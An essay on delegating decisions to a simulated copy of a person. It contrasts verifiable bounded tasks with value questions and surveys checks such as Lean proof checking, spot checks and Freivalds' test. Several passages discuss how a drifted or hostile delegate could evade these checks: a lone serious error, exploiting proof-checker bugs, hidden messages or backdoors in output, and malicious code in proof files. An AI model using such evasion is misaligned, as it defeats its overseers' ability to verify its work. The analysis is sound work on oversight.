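# Checking a simulated delegate: bounded tasks compared with answers about what to value

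## Delegating to a simulated copy of a person

Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, leave the hardest decisions to a simulated copy of a person. The copy gets far more time to think than any living person has, and an AI system then acts on the copy's conclusions. In February 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compared two such arrangements in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Would I think for ten thousand years?* In one, ten copies of Armstrong work on ten theorems for a subjective week each (a week as the copy experiences it) and return proofs or counterexamples. In the other, a single copy thinks about morality for ten thousand years, and what it would do at the end decides what happens. Armstrong thought the theorem work was much safer. The ten thousand years seemed to him "to positively beg for value drift",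 meaning that the copy might end up caring about different things than it did at the start.

People sometimes told Armstrong that building a safe AI will take a lot of thinking anyway, so there is nothing wrong with handing the thinking to a copy. He answered that "more thinking" can mean solving specific problems or changing one's own values. A mathematician who spends a week on a lemma normally ends up with a lemma, but someone who spends ten years on what matters in life may end up wanting different things, and might feel cheated if that were impossible.

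In this section, the *original* is the actual person whose values the process should serve. The *delegate* is the simulated or idealised copy of the original that does the thinking and gives the answers. A *bounded task* is a limited question with a standard of success fixed before the work begins, such as proving a stated theorem. A *value question* asks what is worth pursuing, or what overall goal somebody should adopt. Armstrong worries about delegates who answer value questions.

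### Why anyone would delegate

The case for delegation starts from how hard it is to write down human values. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that what people want is complex and difficult to specify. They recommended theories of ideal preference, which base value on what people would want under improved conditions, as a better starting point. A list of values written today would also preserve today's mistakes. The online encyclopedia Arbital gives an example in its entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle.

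Indirect normativity is the general name for the alternative, in which nobody has to state the AI's values directly. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, describes it as specifying those values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early proposal of this sort in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky called this corrected wish Fred's *volition*. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same correction to humankind as a whole. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had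 grown up further together, and it acts where those wishes agree. One of Yudkowsky's motives was moral growth. Slavery once seemed normal to the people who lived with it, and he wanted the process to look far enough ahead to find which present practices people will later see as wrong.

Fred needs only one more fact to pick the right box. Yudkowsky then considered a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and somebody wants to know what he would put in the code of a benevolent AI. To answer, Fred would need to learn whole disciplines and settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. That would take years, and Yudkowsky wondered whether today's Fred would recognise any of the Freds who might result. He called the gap between the original Fred and these later ones *distance*. It is short if the original would readily agree with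 the conclusion once it was explained, medium if agreement would take extended education and argument, and long if the original would find the conclusion incomprehensible. He thought only short distances were acceptable between ordinary people, since nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He was willing to accept longer distances for an AI, though he considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome before it took effect.

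Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the general idea into a precise definition with an explicit delegate. The output he wanted was a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with utility function U compares its available actions by their expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

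where the sum runs over outcomes o and P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o. It then takes the action with the highest total. Apart from the agent's beliefs about the world, everything it does depends on U, so a mistake in U affects every decision.

The construction starts with a mathematical model of one human brain. The designers specify an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries reflecting on what is good, and U is whatever the person settles on. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this definition to the phrase "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which specifies one exact number even if it is hard to calculate. Christiano's definition is supposed to specify U in the same way. The AI would reason about what the simulation would probably produce without having to run it, much as a person can often predict a friend's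 answer without asking. In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano added that the process would probably output just a number, which the AI would try to control. This changes little here, because a delegate with a settled view of what is good could use it to score what the AI does and report the score.

Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise specification of a goal that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

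He also accepted that the delegate's values might change. For example, the environment gives the delegate apparently unlimited computing power, so it would soon realise that it is living in a hypothetical situation. Christiano expected that the same discovery would change his own views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter morally. The design of the experiment could therefore shift the delegate's values near the start. It is hard to say whether the original person should welcome such a shift.

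### Drift and growth

People apply "value drift" to changes of every sort. LessWrong's *Value Drift* covers any change over time in the values of a person or an AI system, "often in ways that weren't originally intended", and counts personal growth among the causes. EA Forum's *Value drift* allows that drift can be desirable, since people may become wiser. The argument about delegates needs to separate improvements from other changes, so here *growth* means a change in the delegate's values that is an improvement by some standard the original accepts, and *drift* means any other change in those values.

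Both definitions use the original's standards, not the delegate's opinion of its own progress. They are also lenient, because a change that improves matters by one of the original's standards counts as growth even if it looks bad by another.

Under the heading "not every change is an improvement", Arbital suggests that a change might count as progress if it came from learning new facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better. Most people would accept such a standard for small matters. If Fred stops wanting box A when he learns where the diamond is, his choice has clearly improved by his own standards.

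Larger changes in values are harder to sort into growth and drift. An EA Forum post asks readers to imagine learning from their future self that they have moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. A woman might want low taxes and a small state at twenty-five, then vote for high taxes and generous public services at fifty-five. She may have spent those thirty years running a clinic, seen illness ruin careful people, read the research on both sides, and changed her mind slowly and against her own interest. Or she may have moved to a city where all her friends voted that way, found disagreement tiring, and picked up the arguments afterwards. (The example works equally well with the politics reversed.) By her standards at twenty-five, the years at the clinic would probably count as growth and the years of fitting in as drift. But at fifty-five she votes the same way and gives the same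 reasons in both stories. She also says, sincerely, that she knows more now. This is true in both stories, since her friends in the city will have taught her plenty of facts, most of them supporting one side.

Her younger self, hearing only the conclusion and the reasons for it, could not tell which life she had led. Rejecting every future self who had changed would not help either. One commenter under Armstrong's post worried less about values drifting than about values becoming fixed in the wrong place, as happens when people form their views in youth and defend them ever after as a closed system. If a delegate came back from ten thousand years of thought with every opinion intact, it could have been right all along or have stopped considering other views in the first decade.

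### Armstrong's rough guides to the danger

Many possible assignments fall between a week on a theorem and ten thousand years on morality. Armstrong would have liked a theory of human values to sort them. Without one, he suggested using common sense about how long the copy thinks, what kind of problem it works on and how much information it can output.

How long the simulated person works matters because values usually take time to change. People who spend a week working alone on a hard calculation come home with the same loyalties. Ten thousand years is more than a hundred human lifetimes, and nobody has observed what happens to a human mind over that much time.

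The kind of problem matters because thinking about some questions can change what a person values. A delegate can spend months working out whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers without asking itself what it cares about. But deciding whether the suffering of animals should count as much as the suffering of people may consist in coming to care differently. Another commenter under the post drew a similar distinction. He worried more about a copy that had lived a general life for ten thousand years than about one that had thought about a single problem. He made an exception for metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), where he probably wanted his values to change somewhat.

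Bandwidth is the amount of information that leaves the simulation. If the original asks whether a bridge design will carry a given load and accepts only yes or no, a delegate with strange new values can at worst give the wrong answer. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million different messages (2^20 is 1,048,576), and a delegate that writes the constitution of a new society, or the complete goal of an AI, can put its values into every line. But even a one-word answer can still do great harm if the question is consequential enough, such as "Should the AI take control of the world's governments?"

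The guides can therefore conflict. Ten long proofs are a lot of output, yet Armstrong placed them at the safe end. Another commenter proposed a plan for a research team that has a one-week lead over its dangerous competitors but needs about five years of thought, part of it on metaethics and on how to defend against drift. An AI would simulate the team in a copy of a pleasant town with at least thirty people, ideally a few hundred, including friends and family. Five years is short for these proposals and the surroundings are humane, but the problem is partly about values and the output is a design for everything that comes after. The commenter judged the plan useful and unlikely to be dangerous, but Armstrong's guides don't make clear how safe it is.

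It is also hard to define "a copy of Stuart Armstrong thought for ten thousand years", as Armstrong pointed out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists the choices that somebody has to make first: whose brain to model, at what age to start, what surroundings to simulate and for how long. Each could alter the result. The delegate's values might settle down in the long run, in which case the exact stopping point would not matter, but no one knows whether they would.

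### Could the delegate guard itself?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked under Armstrong's post why anyone needed to solve the problem now, since the delegate could spend its first few years working out how to protect itself against later drift. The social side seemed more urgent to Dai. A person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad, so the designers would have to simulate a group of people and get its dynamics right from the start, before the group could repair its own rules.

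Armstrong was not reassured, because he had already found problems in such schemes that other people had not expected, and he thought the simulation would have failed with one of those people inside. He would trust few others with the job, and said "I barely trust myself". He expected to fail if he tried to preserve his values with only the resources inside the simulation, though he allowed that social arrangements might work. He also thought the word "simulation" made people careless. He argued that nobody would accept a plan to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years and then adopt whatever they came up with, and that a simulation would probably be more alienating than the house. Dai replied that the real world may soon be alien enough to cause values to drift anyway, so a carefully built virtual environment could be the safer place to think.

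Dai's suggestion is stronger than Armstrong's answer implies. A few years is short compared with ten thousand, and a delegate at the start of its work still closely resembles the original. But to build a defence against drift in those years, the delegate must decide which future changes in its values to block and which to allow, and that is itself a value question. A mistake at this stage would shape all the thinking that followed. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* raised a practical version of this problem against Christiano, arguing that the first simulated person would have to create a community, organise it and keep it from drifting while also preventing drift in themselves, which is "far too hard for one person".

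Refusing to delegate also carries risk. A commenter told Armstrong that one can either do what one would have done after thinking for N years, and risk drift, or act after less thought, and risk errors that more thought would have caught. It is not obvious that acting early is better. The same commenter suggested running many copies and seeing whether they agreed. Someone else proposed that living humans do the ten thousand years of thinking themselves, passing the task from one generation to the next. That would require the world to avoid catastrophe for all that time, and people's values would be unlikely to stay fixed over several hundred generations.

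The original has reason both to want the delegate's answer and to fear it. A delegate whose values have changed would judge the change by its new values, and might well approve even if the change was drift. The original still has the old standards, but it has not done the delegate's thinking and may not be able to follow it. It is unclear how the original could tell that the delegate has drifted.

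## How the results of a bounded task are checked

The original often doesn't need to know whether the delegate has drifted when the task is bounded. Suppose one of Armstrong's ten copies spends its week on a theorem, comes to despise everything Armstrong cares about, and still hands in a proof. Armstrong can check the proof line by line, and if each line follows from the lines before it, the theorem is true regardless of the copy's values.

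Computer scientists use the same idea on software they do not trust. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a *certificate* with each answer, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to verify. One of its examples amounts to dividing guests between two tables so that no two enemies sit together. If the program answers that this is possible, the certificate is a seating plan, and the host only has to check that it separates every pair on the list of enemies. If the program answers that it is impossible, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which cannot work with an odd number. The host can see this without knowing how the program found the ring.

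If the certificate is bad, the host rejects the answer. The answer may still have been right, because a bug can corrupt only the certificate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on the same method, describes it as transferring trust from a complex program to a validator that is typically simple enough to prove correct. A delegate that has been thinking for ten thousand years is an extremely complex unverified program, so transferring trust to a validator is attractive here too.

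### Full verification with a proof checker

In mathematics the validator can be a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Much of the software around Lean helps authors, for example by filling in routine steps, and nobody has to trust that part. The finished proof goes to a small program, the *kernel*, which accepts it only if every step obeys Lean's rules of logic, regardless of who wrote it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own, since an attacker could bypass the other software and submit a faulty proof directly.

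Authors can write "sorry" in place of a step in a Lean proof, so a careful user also asks Lean to list the axioms (assumptions) behind the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that may appear in this list. A missing step appears as an additional axiom.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalized in Lean the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, made up of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1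 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could read that much code carefully, but nobody needs to read it all to find out whether the proof is valid.

The work exposed errors in the published human arguments. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions the author forgot to state. But Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the largest of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A failed check therefore shows that an argument does not work, but not that its conclusion is false.

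The checker can have faults of its own. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted it because of an unrelated bug. De Moura reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after somebody isolated the problem. Lean has since added a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof of its consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that builds it. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it, as con-leche's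 author recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

Some people worried that AI agents might look for such bugs instead of writing the proofs they were asked for. Breitner had not yet seen an agent do this unless somebody told it to. A hostile delegate with centuries to work would be a more serious threat. But it has to hand over a fixed file, which the original can keep and run through better checkers later, including ones written after the delegate finished.

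### Spot checks

Checking everything can take too much computing power or human work. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician who runs the blog Xena recalls trying to compile the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic generated for Fermat's Last Theorem. His first attempt quickly ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of it. Other tasks have no automatic checker, so a person has to redo the work by hand.

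A *spot check* is the full verification of a random sample of the delegate's outputs. Suppose a delegate has calculated 10,000 drug doses for a hospital, and a share f of them is wrong. A dose picked at random is right with probability 1 − f. If a pharmacist picks n doses independently, all of them are right with probability (1 − f)^n, so

P(at least one wrong dose in the sample) = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

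With f = 5% and n = 59, the chance that every sampled dose is right is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the pharmacist finds at least one error about 95% of the time. To keep the same 95% chance, the pharmacist would have to check 299 doses if 1% were wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% were wrong. As a rule of thumb, the sample needs about 3/f doses.

The pharmacist has to draw the sample after the delegate has handed in all its work. A delegate that knew which 59 doses would be recalculated could get those right and calculate the rest however it liked. If 5% of the doses are wrong, the batch contains 500 wrong doses and the sample will include about three of them. Correcting only those three would leave nearly 500 in place, so the sensible response to finding an error is to reject the batch.

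If 9,999 doses are right and one is ten times too high, a random sample of 59 different doses has a 59/10,000 chance of including the wrong one, or about 0.6%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the pharmacist would have to recalculate 9,500 of the 10,000 doses, which is almost as much work as recalculating them all. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the general figure for a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. One random check guarantees only a 1/J chance of exposing a faulty schedule, because the schedule may break just one requirement.

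The formula also does not account for how serious an error is. A fatal dose is as likely to be sampled as a harmless rounding mistake. The pharmacist can reduce this problem by checking every dose of the most dangerous drugs and sampling the others, provided that somebody knows in advance which drugs those are. Spot checks are good at finding the scattered errors that carelessness tends to produce, but a delegate that wanted to do harm would have reason to make only one error, and a serious one.

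### Consistency tests with a guarantee

A *consistency test* checks whether several answers fit together, without needing to know the right answer. An old example is *casting out nines*, which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra. To test a multiplication, the checker adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. The factors' digits, multiplied and reduced the same way, should give the same digit as the result. For 123 × 45 = 5535, the factors give 6 and 9, and their product, 54, reduces to 9. The result 5535 also reduces to 9, so it passes. The wrong result 5355 would pass too, because swapping digits does not change their sum. Anyone who knows the test can write false results that always pass it.

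Randomness can remove such permanent blind spots. The digit-sum test compares remainders after division by nine. McConnell and colleagues show that the same test with a randomly chosen prime in place of nine detects any wrong product with high probability, if the range of primes is large enough. Someone making up a false result cannot tailor it to the prime, because the prime is chosen afterwards.

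*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) made tests of this sort a subject of study. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* gives the two conditions that define a *program checker*. If a program is correct on all inputs, the checker must always approve its answer. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must reject it with overwhelming probability. Neither condition covers a correct answer from a program that is wrong on other inputs, so the checker may approve or reject it. The user learns about this one answer but cannot conclude that the program is correct in general.

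The standard example is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Suppose A and B are matrices with n rows and n columns, and a delegate returns a matrix C that it says equals the product AB. To work out one entry of AB, a person multiplies each entry in a row of A by the matching entry in a column of B and adds up the results. That takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in total. Faster methods exist, but their code is more complex and so more likely to contain bugs.

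Freivalds' test avoids computing AB:

1. Choose a random vector r, a column of n numbers, by tossing a fair coin for each number to make it 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r. This gives Cr.
4. Reject C if the two results differ. Otherwise C passes this round.

If C is right, A(Br) and Cr are always equal, so the test never rejects a correct product. If C is wrong, it may still pass by luck. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic*, gives a small example. Let A and B both be the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. The correct product is again the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let the delegate return a C whose rows are (0, 1) and (0, 1). There are four possible vectors r:

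| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | C passes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | C fails |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | C fails |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | C passes |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so C passes a round with probability 1/2. No wrong product has a higher chance of passing. To see why, let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. C passes only if Dr is all zeros. Since C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry d. Suppose the coins have been tossed for every number in r except the one that multiplies d. That row's entry in Dr will be some total s if the last coin gives 0, and s + d if it gives 1. These totals differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the last coin exposes the error with probability at least 1/2.

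Each round uses a fresh vector, so a wrong product survives k rounds with probability at most (1/2)^k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the ordinary method of computing the product takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes about three million and 20 rounds take about 60 million. This reduction depends on accepting the small chance of error. Chen proves that a check without randomness, which has to be right on every input, takes essentially as much computation as multiplying the matrices.

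Freivalds' test is much better than a spot check at finding a lone error. The product of two such matrices has a million entries, and if a single one is wrong, recalculating 20 random entries finds it with probability 1 in 50,000. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test miss it less than once in a million tries, because every entry of C has an even chance of entering each round's calculation. The test works this well because arithmetic ties C to A and B. Consistency alone guarantees much less, since a set of answers about values might fit together perfectly and still be wrong.

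### Harmless drift

All these checks rely on a standard of correctness that does not depend on the delegate's values. The original fixes the statement of the theorem before the work begins, and Lean's rules of logic are the same for everyone. The entries of A and B determine their product. For the drug doses, the pharmacist has a formula and the patients' records. An *independent standard* is anything that settles whether an answer is right and that the original can consult without trusting the delegate's changed judgement. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* points out that a certificate for a sorted list depends only on what sorting means, so one validator can serve every program that sorts. The same validator could also check a list sorted by any delegate.

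Such a check often fails to detect drift. If a faithful copy and a drifted copy both submit valid proofs, the kernel accepts both, and the original learns nothing about how they differ. A failed check is also weak evidence of drift. Mathematicians once published a faulty proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and nobody would infer from that mistake that their values had changed.

The check makes the drift harmless, at least to the correctness of the answer. The drifted copy can submit a valid proof, which is what the original wanted; an invalid proof, which the kernel will reject; or nothing. The copy's motives make no difference to any of these outcomes. Zhang and colleagues build this into their model of a person questioning an AI system. They assume that the system has unlimited computing power and may use any strategy, and they count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance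 of exposing a false claim however the system responds.

Spot checks give weaker protection. The hospital will use thousands of doses that nobody recalculated, and a drifted delegate can still hurt patients through those. No check of this kind protects against a delegate that holds back. If a copy reports that it worked hard all week and found neither a proof nor a counterexample, no certificate can confirm the report, so the original can't tell honest failure from refusal. Usually the original only loses some time, but the harm could be greater if the original takes the lack of a proof as a sign that the theorem is false.

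### What a passed check leaves open

A proof checker tests whether a proof establishes a formal statement, not whether the statement means what the original intended. Xena illustrates this with a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false, but it still compiles. This error would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. It is worse if the original accidentally writes something trivial, because the delegate can prove it in a minute and Lean's kernel will accept the proof.

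Longer statements are harder to get right. Axiom's version of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Reading them is a lot of work, though far less than reading 43.1 million lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's code proves it. He also looked at 290 mathematical results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and found that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

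An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The resulting formal proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the written argument was correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. An original who wants to rely on the delegate's explanation, and not just on the theorem, needs to check the explanation separately.

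The original should therefore write the formal statement, or at least have someone other than the delegate write it. The Lean Language Reference recommends this for proofs whose authors might be trying to mislead, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem. According to the manual, the user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the protected environment in which it runs, and the wording of the theorem in the trusted file.

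Outside mathematics, specifications are usually vaguer. Even a specification for sorting a list can leave gaps. If it says only that the numbers must come out in increasing order, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Gaps are harder to see in the specification for a bridge. A delegate may design one that carries the stated load but sways dangerously in the wind, because the specification didn't mention wind. If the original tries to close all the gaps by asking for a "good" bridge, somebody has to judge what is good, and if the delegate does, the answer depends on its values again. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases from their model, which covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

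An output can also do harm through features that the check ignores. Lean proofs are computer code, and according to the Lean Language Reference, that code can perform arbitrary actions while the computer builds the proof. A malicious file could take over the machine before the kernel checks anything, so Xena's author put Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, before trying to compile them. A proof that is safe to run may still carry a message to its human readers. Most theorems have many valid proofs, and the delegate chooses which one to send, what to name the variables and what to write in the comments. Similarly, a program that passes all its tests might contain a hidden way in for intruders.

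Armstrong's guides raise a puzzle by placing ten long proofs at the safe end, even though they are a lot of output. The original can reduce the output by running the checker in a sandbox, deleting the proofs and keeping only the verdicts. A theorem cannot have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample, so for each of the ten theorems the delegate can only deliver the true result or withhold it. That leaves 2^10 = 1,024 possible messages, which is far too few to convey a plan or a philosophy. The drawback is that the original learns which theorems are true without seeing why.

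Even a verdict alone can be dangerous if the task was badly chosen. A proof that a widely used encryption method has a practical weakness would help criminals whether a faithful or a drifted copy found it, and Lean would accept the proof in either case.

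## Why an answer about values may have nothing to be checked against

Suppose a keen birdwatcher asks a delegate what people should do about the suffering of wild animals. After a thousand years of thought, it answers that they should replace the world's forests with gardens where nothing eats anything else. The birdwatcher is appalled. The delegate may have understood something about pain in nature that she has avoided thinking about all her life, or it may have lost, at some point in those thousand years, whatever makes her love forests. If it had sent her a proof, she could have checked it in Lean without considering the delegate's motives, but she has no program that can check its advice about forests.

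Written out as an argument, the worry looks like this:

1. To tell from an answer whether the delegate has drifted, the original needs an independent standard for that answer.
2. The possible standards are observation, the original's present values, the values that ideal deliberation would reach, and other people's judgement.
3. Observation does not settle what is worth pursuing.
4. The original cannot rely on her present values, because she asked for the deliberation in order to correct them.
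5. She learns what ideal deliberation would conclude only from the delegate, and she does not know whether to trust the delegate.
6. Other people judge by their own values, which may be mistaken or just different from hers.

Therefore the original cannot tell from the answer whether the delegate has drifted. This conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

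Wei Dai drew a similar contrast with mathematics in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). A proof can end a mathematical debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. In philosophy someone can always raise a new argument, and Dai thought there might be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every question.

### Does the original need a standard?

People know many things that they cannot directly verify. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives an example in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). He knows that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made a cup of soup and vanished, even though nobody can go back and look. He thinks people also know the answers to some hard philosophical questions without being able to verify them.

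This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that only checkable claims can be known, but it helps the birdwatcher less. Adelstein can dismiss the leprechaun because he has good reason to trust his own reasoning about bedrooms. The birdwatcher could accept the gardens in the same way if she had good reason to trust the delegate's reasoning about forests, but she is still trying to find out whether she does.

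The first premise also asks for too much if a standard has to settle the question, because evidence would already help her. Call a delegate faithful if it has not drifted, although it may have grown. By Bayes' rule,

odds of drift after the answer = odds of drift before × P(answer | drifted) / P(answer | faithful).

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the delegate has drifted, or odds of 1 to 9. If drifted delegates are 20 times as likely as faithful ones to recommend the gardens, the recommendation raises the odds to 20 to 9, or about 69%. If both kinds are equally likely to recommend them, the chance stays at 10%. To choose between 69% and 10%, she has to estimate how often a faithful delegate would recommend the gardens, which is close to the question she gave the delegate because she couldn't answer it herself.

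She could still be almost certain that something had gone wrong if the delegate had told her to burn the forests for fun. The argument is strongest for answers that surprise the original without being monstrous, and a thousand years of honest thought might well produce some.

She may not be able to skip the answer and look at the delegate's values directly. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined a robot called Clippy with a special slot for its goal, where its programmers had written that it should maximise paperclips. Anyone could read the slot before and after a thousand years and compare. But Carlsmith assumed that people have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. The same would be true of a faithful copy of a person.

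### Observation

Observation matters a great deal to the birdwatcher's question, because she can use it to learn how many fledglings die in their first month, and perhaps one day whether a beetle feels pain. She might check the factual parts of the answer. But she and the delegate could agree on every fact about a forest and still disagree about whether to keep it.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophical thought differs much less from other thought than many philosophers suppose. If he is right, whatever helps scientists find their mistakes might also help with delegates. Dai had doubts about this in 2023, because people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and the methods look different. Dai thought it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both. The post *Automating philosophy if Timothy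 Williamson is correct* (2026) compares the two positions and concludes, without confidence, that Dai is more likely to be correct.

In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) contrasts moral experts with physicists, who can disagree about fundamental theory and remain experts as long as their theories fit the same observations. In ethics, the nearest thing to an observation is a judgement about a case, for example that a doctor may hasten the death of a terminally ill patient who asks for it. But people turn to moral experts largely because they disagree about such judgements or do not know what to think. If the birdwatcher sees a hawk take a finch and finds it magnificent, while the delegate finds it horrible, neither can settle the disagreement by appealing to what the hawk did.

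The birdwatcher could try living with the answer, perhaps by spending a year in one of the delegate's gardens and noticing whether she misses the hawks. A commenter under Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) argued that people get lost in long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing their conclusions against reality. He said building a company had taught him more about his values than reading or thinking could have in the same time.

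That year seems to provide some evidence, but it could also change her. Carlsmith described a machine that produces bliss, whose users regularly come to believe that time in the machine is the highest good. Someone who values other things learns that they would come to believe this too. They might believe it because they had learned how good the experience is, or just because they had become an addict who approves of the addiction. Likewise, if the birdwatcher comes out of the garden converted, she has to ask whether she learned something there or her values just drifted.

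### The original's present values

Growth by definition means improvement by a standard the original person accepts, so the birdwatcher must already have standards. It is not obvious why she cannot apply them to the answer.

Many of these standards concern how a change came about. No one can tell that from the answer alone, just as no one could tell from the woman's vote at fifty-five whether she had spent thirty years at the clinic or among like-minded friends.

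Other standards concern the content of the answer. If she rejects every conclusion that conflicts with her present values, she will reject growth along with drift. But a clever delegate whose values have drifted can lead her to any conclusion if she accepts whatever comes with impressive reasons.

A sensible person would do neither, and would trust a few convictions more than any long argument against them. This is the best objection to the fourth premise, because a person can want to correct some of her values without doubting all of them at once. Carlsmith was unsure whether the different people he might become after reflection would agree with each other, but he doubted that many of them would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. Such an answer would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

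A person can therefore use her firm convictions to detect some drift. But the birdwatcher delegated the question about wild animals because her convictions about it are weak or conflict with each other. For example, she loves hawks and hates cruelty. Her present values are least useful for checking the delegate on the questions where she most needs its help.

### What ideal deliberation would conclude

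Perhaps the delegate's answer is right if it matches what the birdwatcher would conclude by deliberating perfectly. To check this, she would have to know that conclusion from some source other than the delegate.

In an early discussion on an AI alignment forum, a participant raised this problem about a related plan, in which a program infers a person's values from their behaviour. The participant said that if the procedure is wrong, there is no way to tell, "since there is no feedback". Designers can check a short-term prediction, such as that someone will order tea, within hours and improve the program if it was wrong, but they may never get such a correction for a report of what someone ultimately values.

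Another participant asked everyone to imagine a species of intelligent aliens, with values and biases unlike ours, who cooperate fully with human researchers. He expected that humans would understand the aliens' values well enough after thousands of brilliant people had studied them for generations. He compared the work to discovering the laws of physics, and suggested testing a proposed description of someone's values on simple scenarios. He conceded that this would leave a lot of room for error in complicated scenarios. In reply, another participant doubted that there was one set of values to discover. People may have conflicting preferences, and conflicting preferences about those preferences. These would develop differently depending on the path people's reflection took.

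Dai compared philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's general Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and stops, but Schmidhuber's can go back and edit what it has printed. It counts as having solved a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the last one leaves the right answer. It never signals that it has finished, so a person watching the output cannot know whether another edit is coming.

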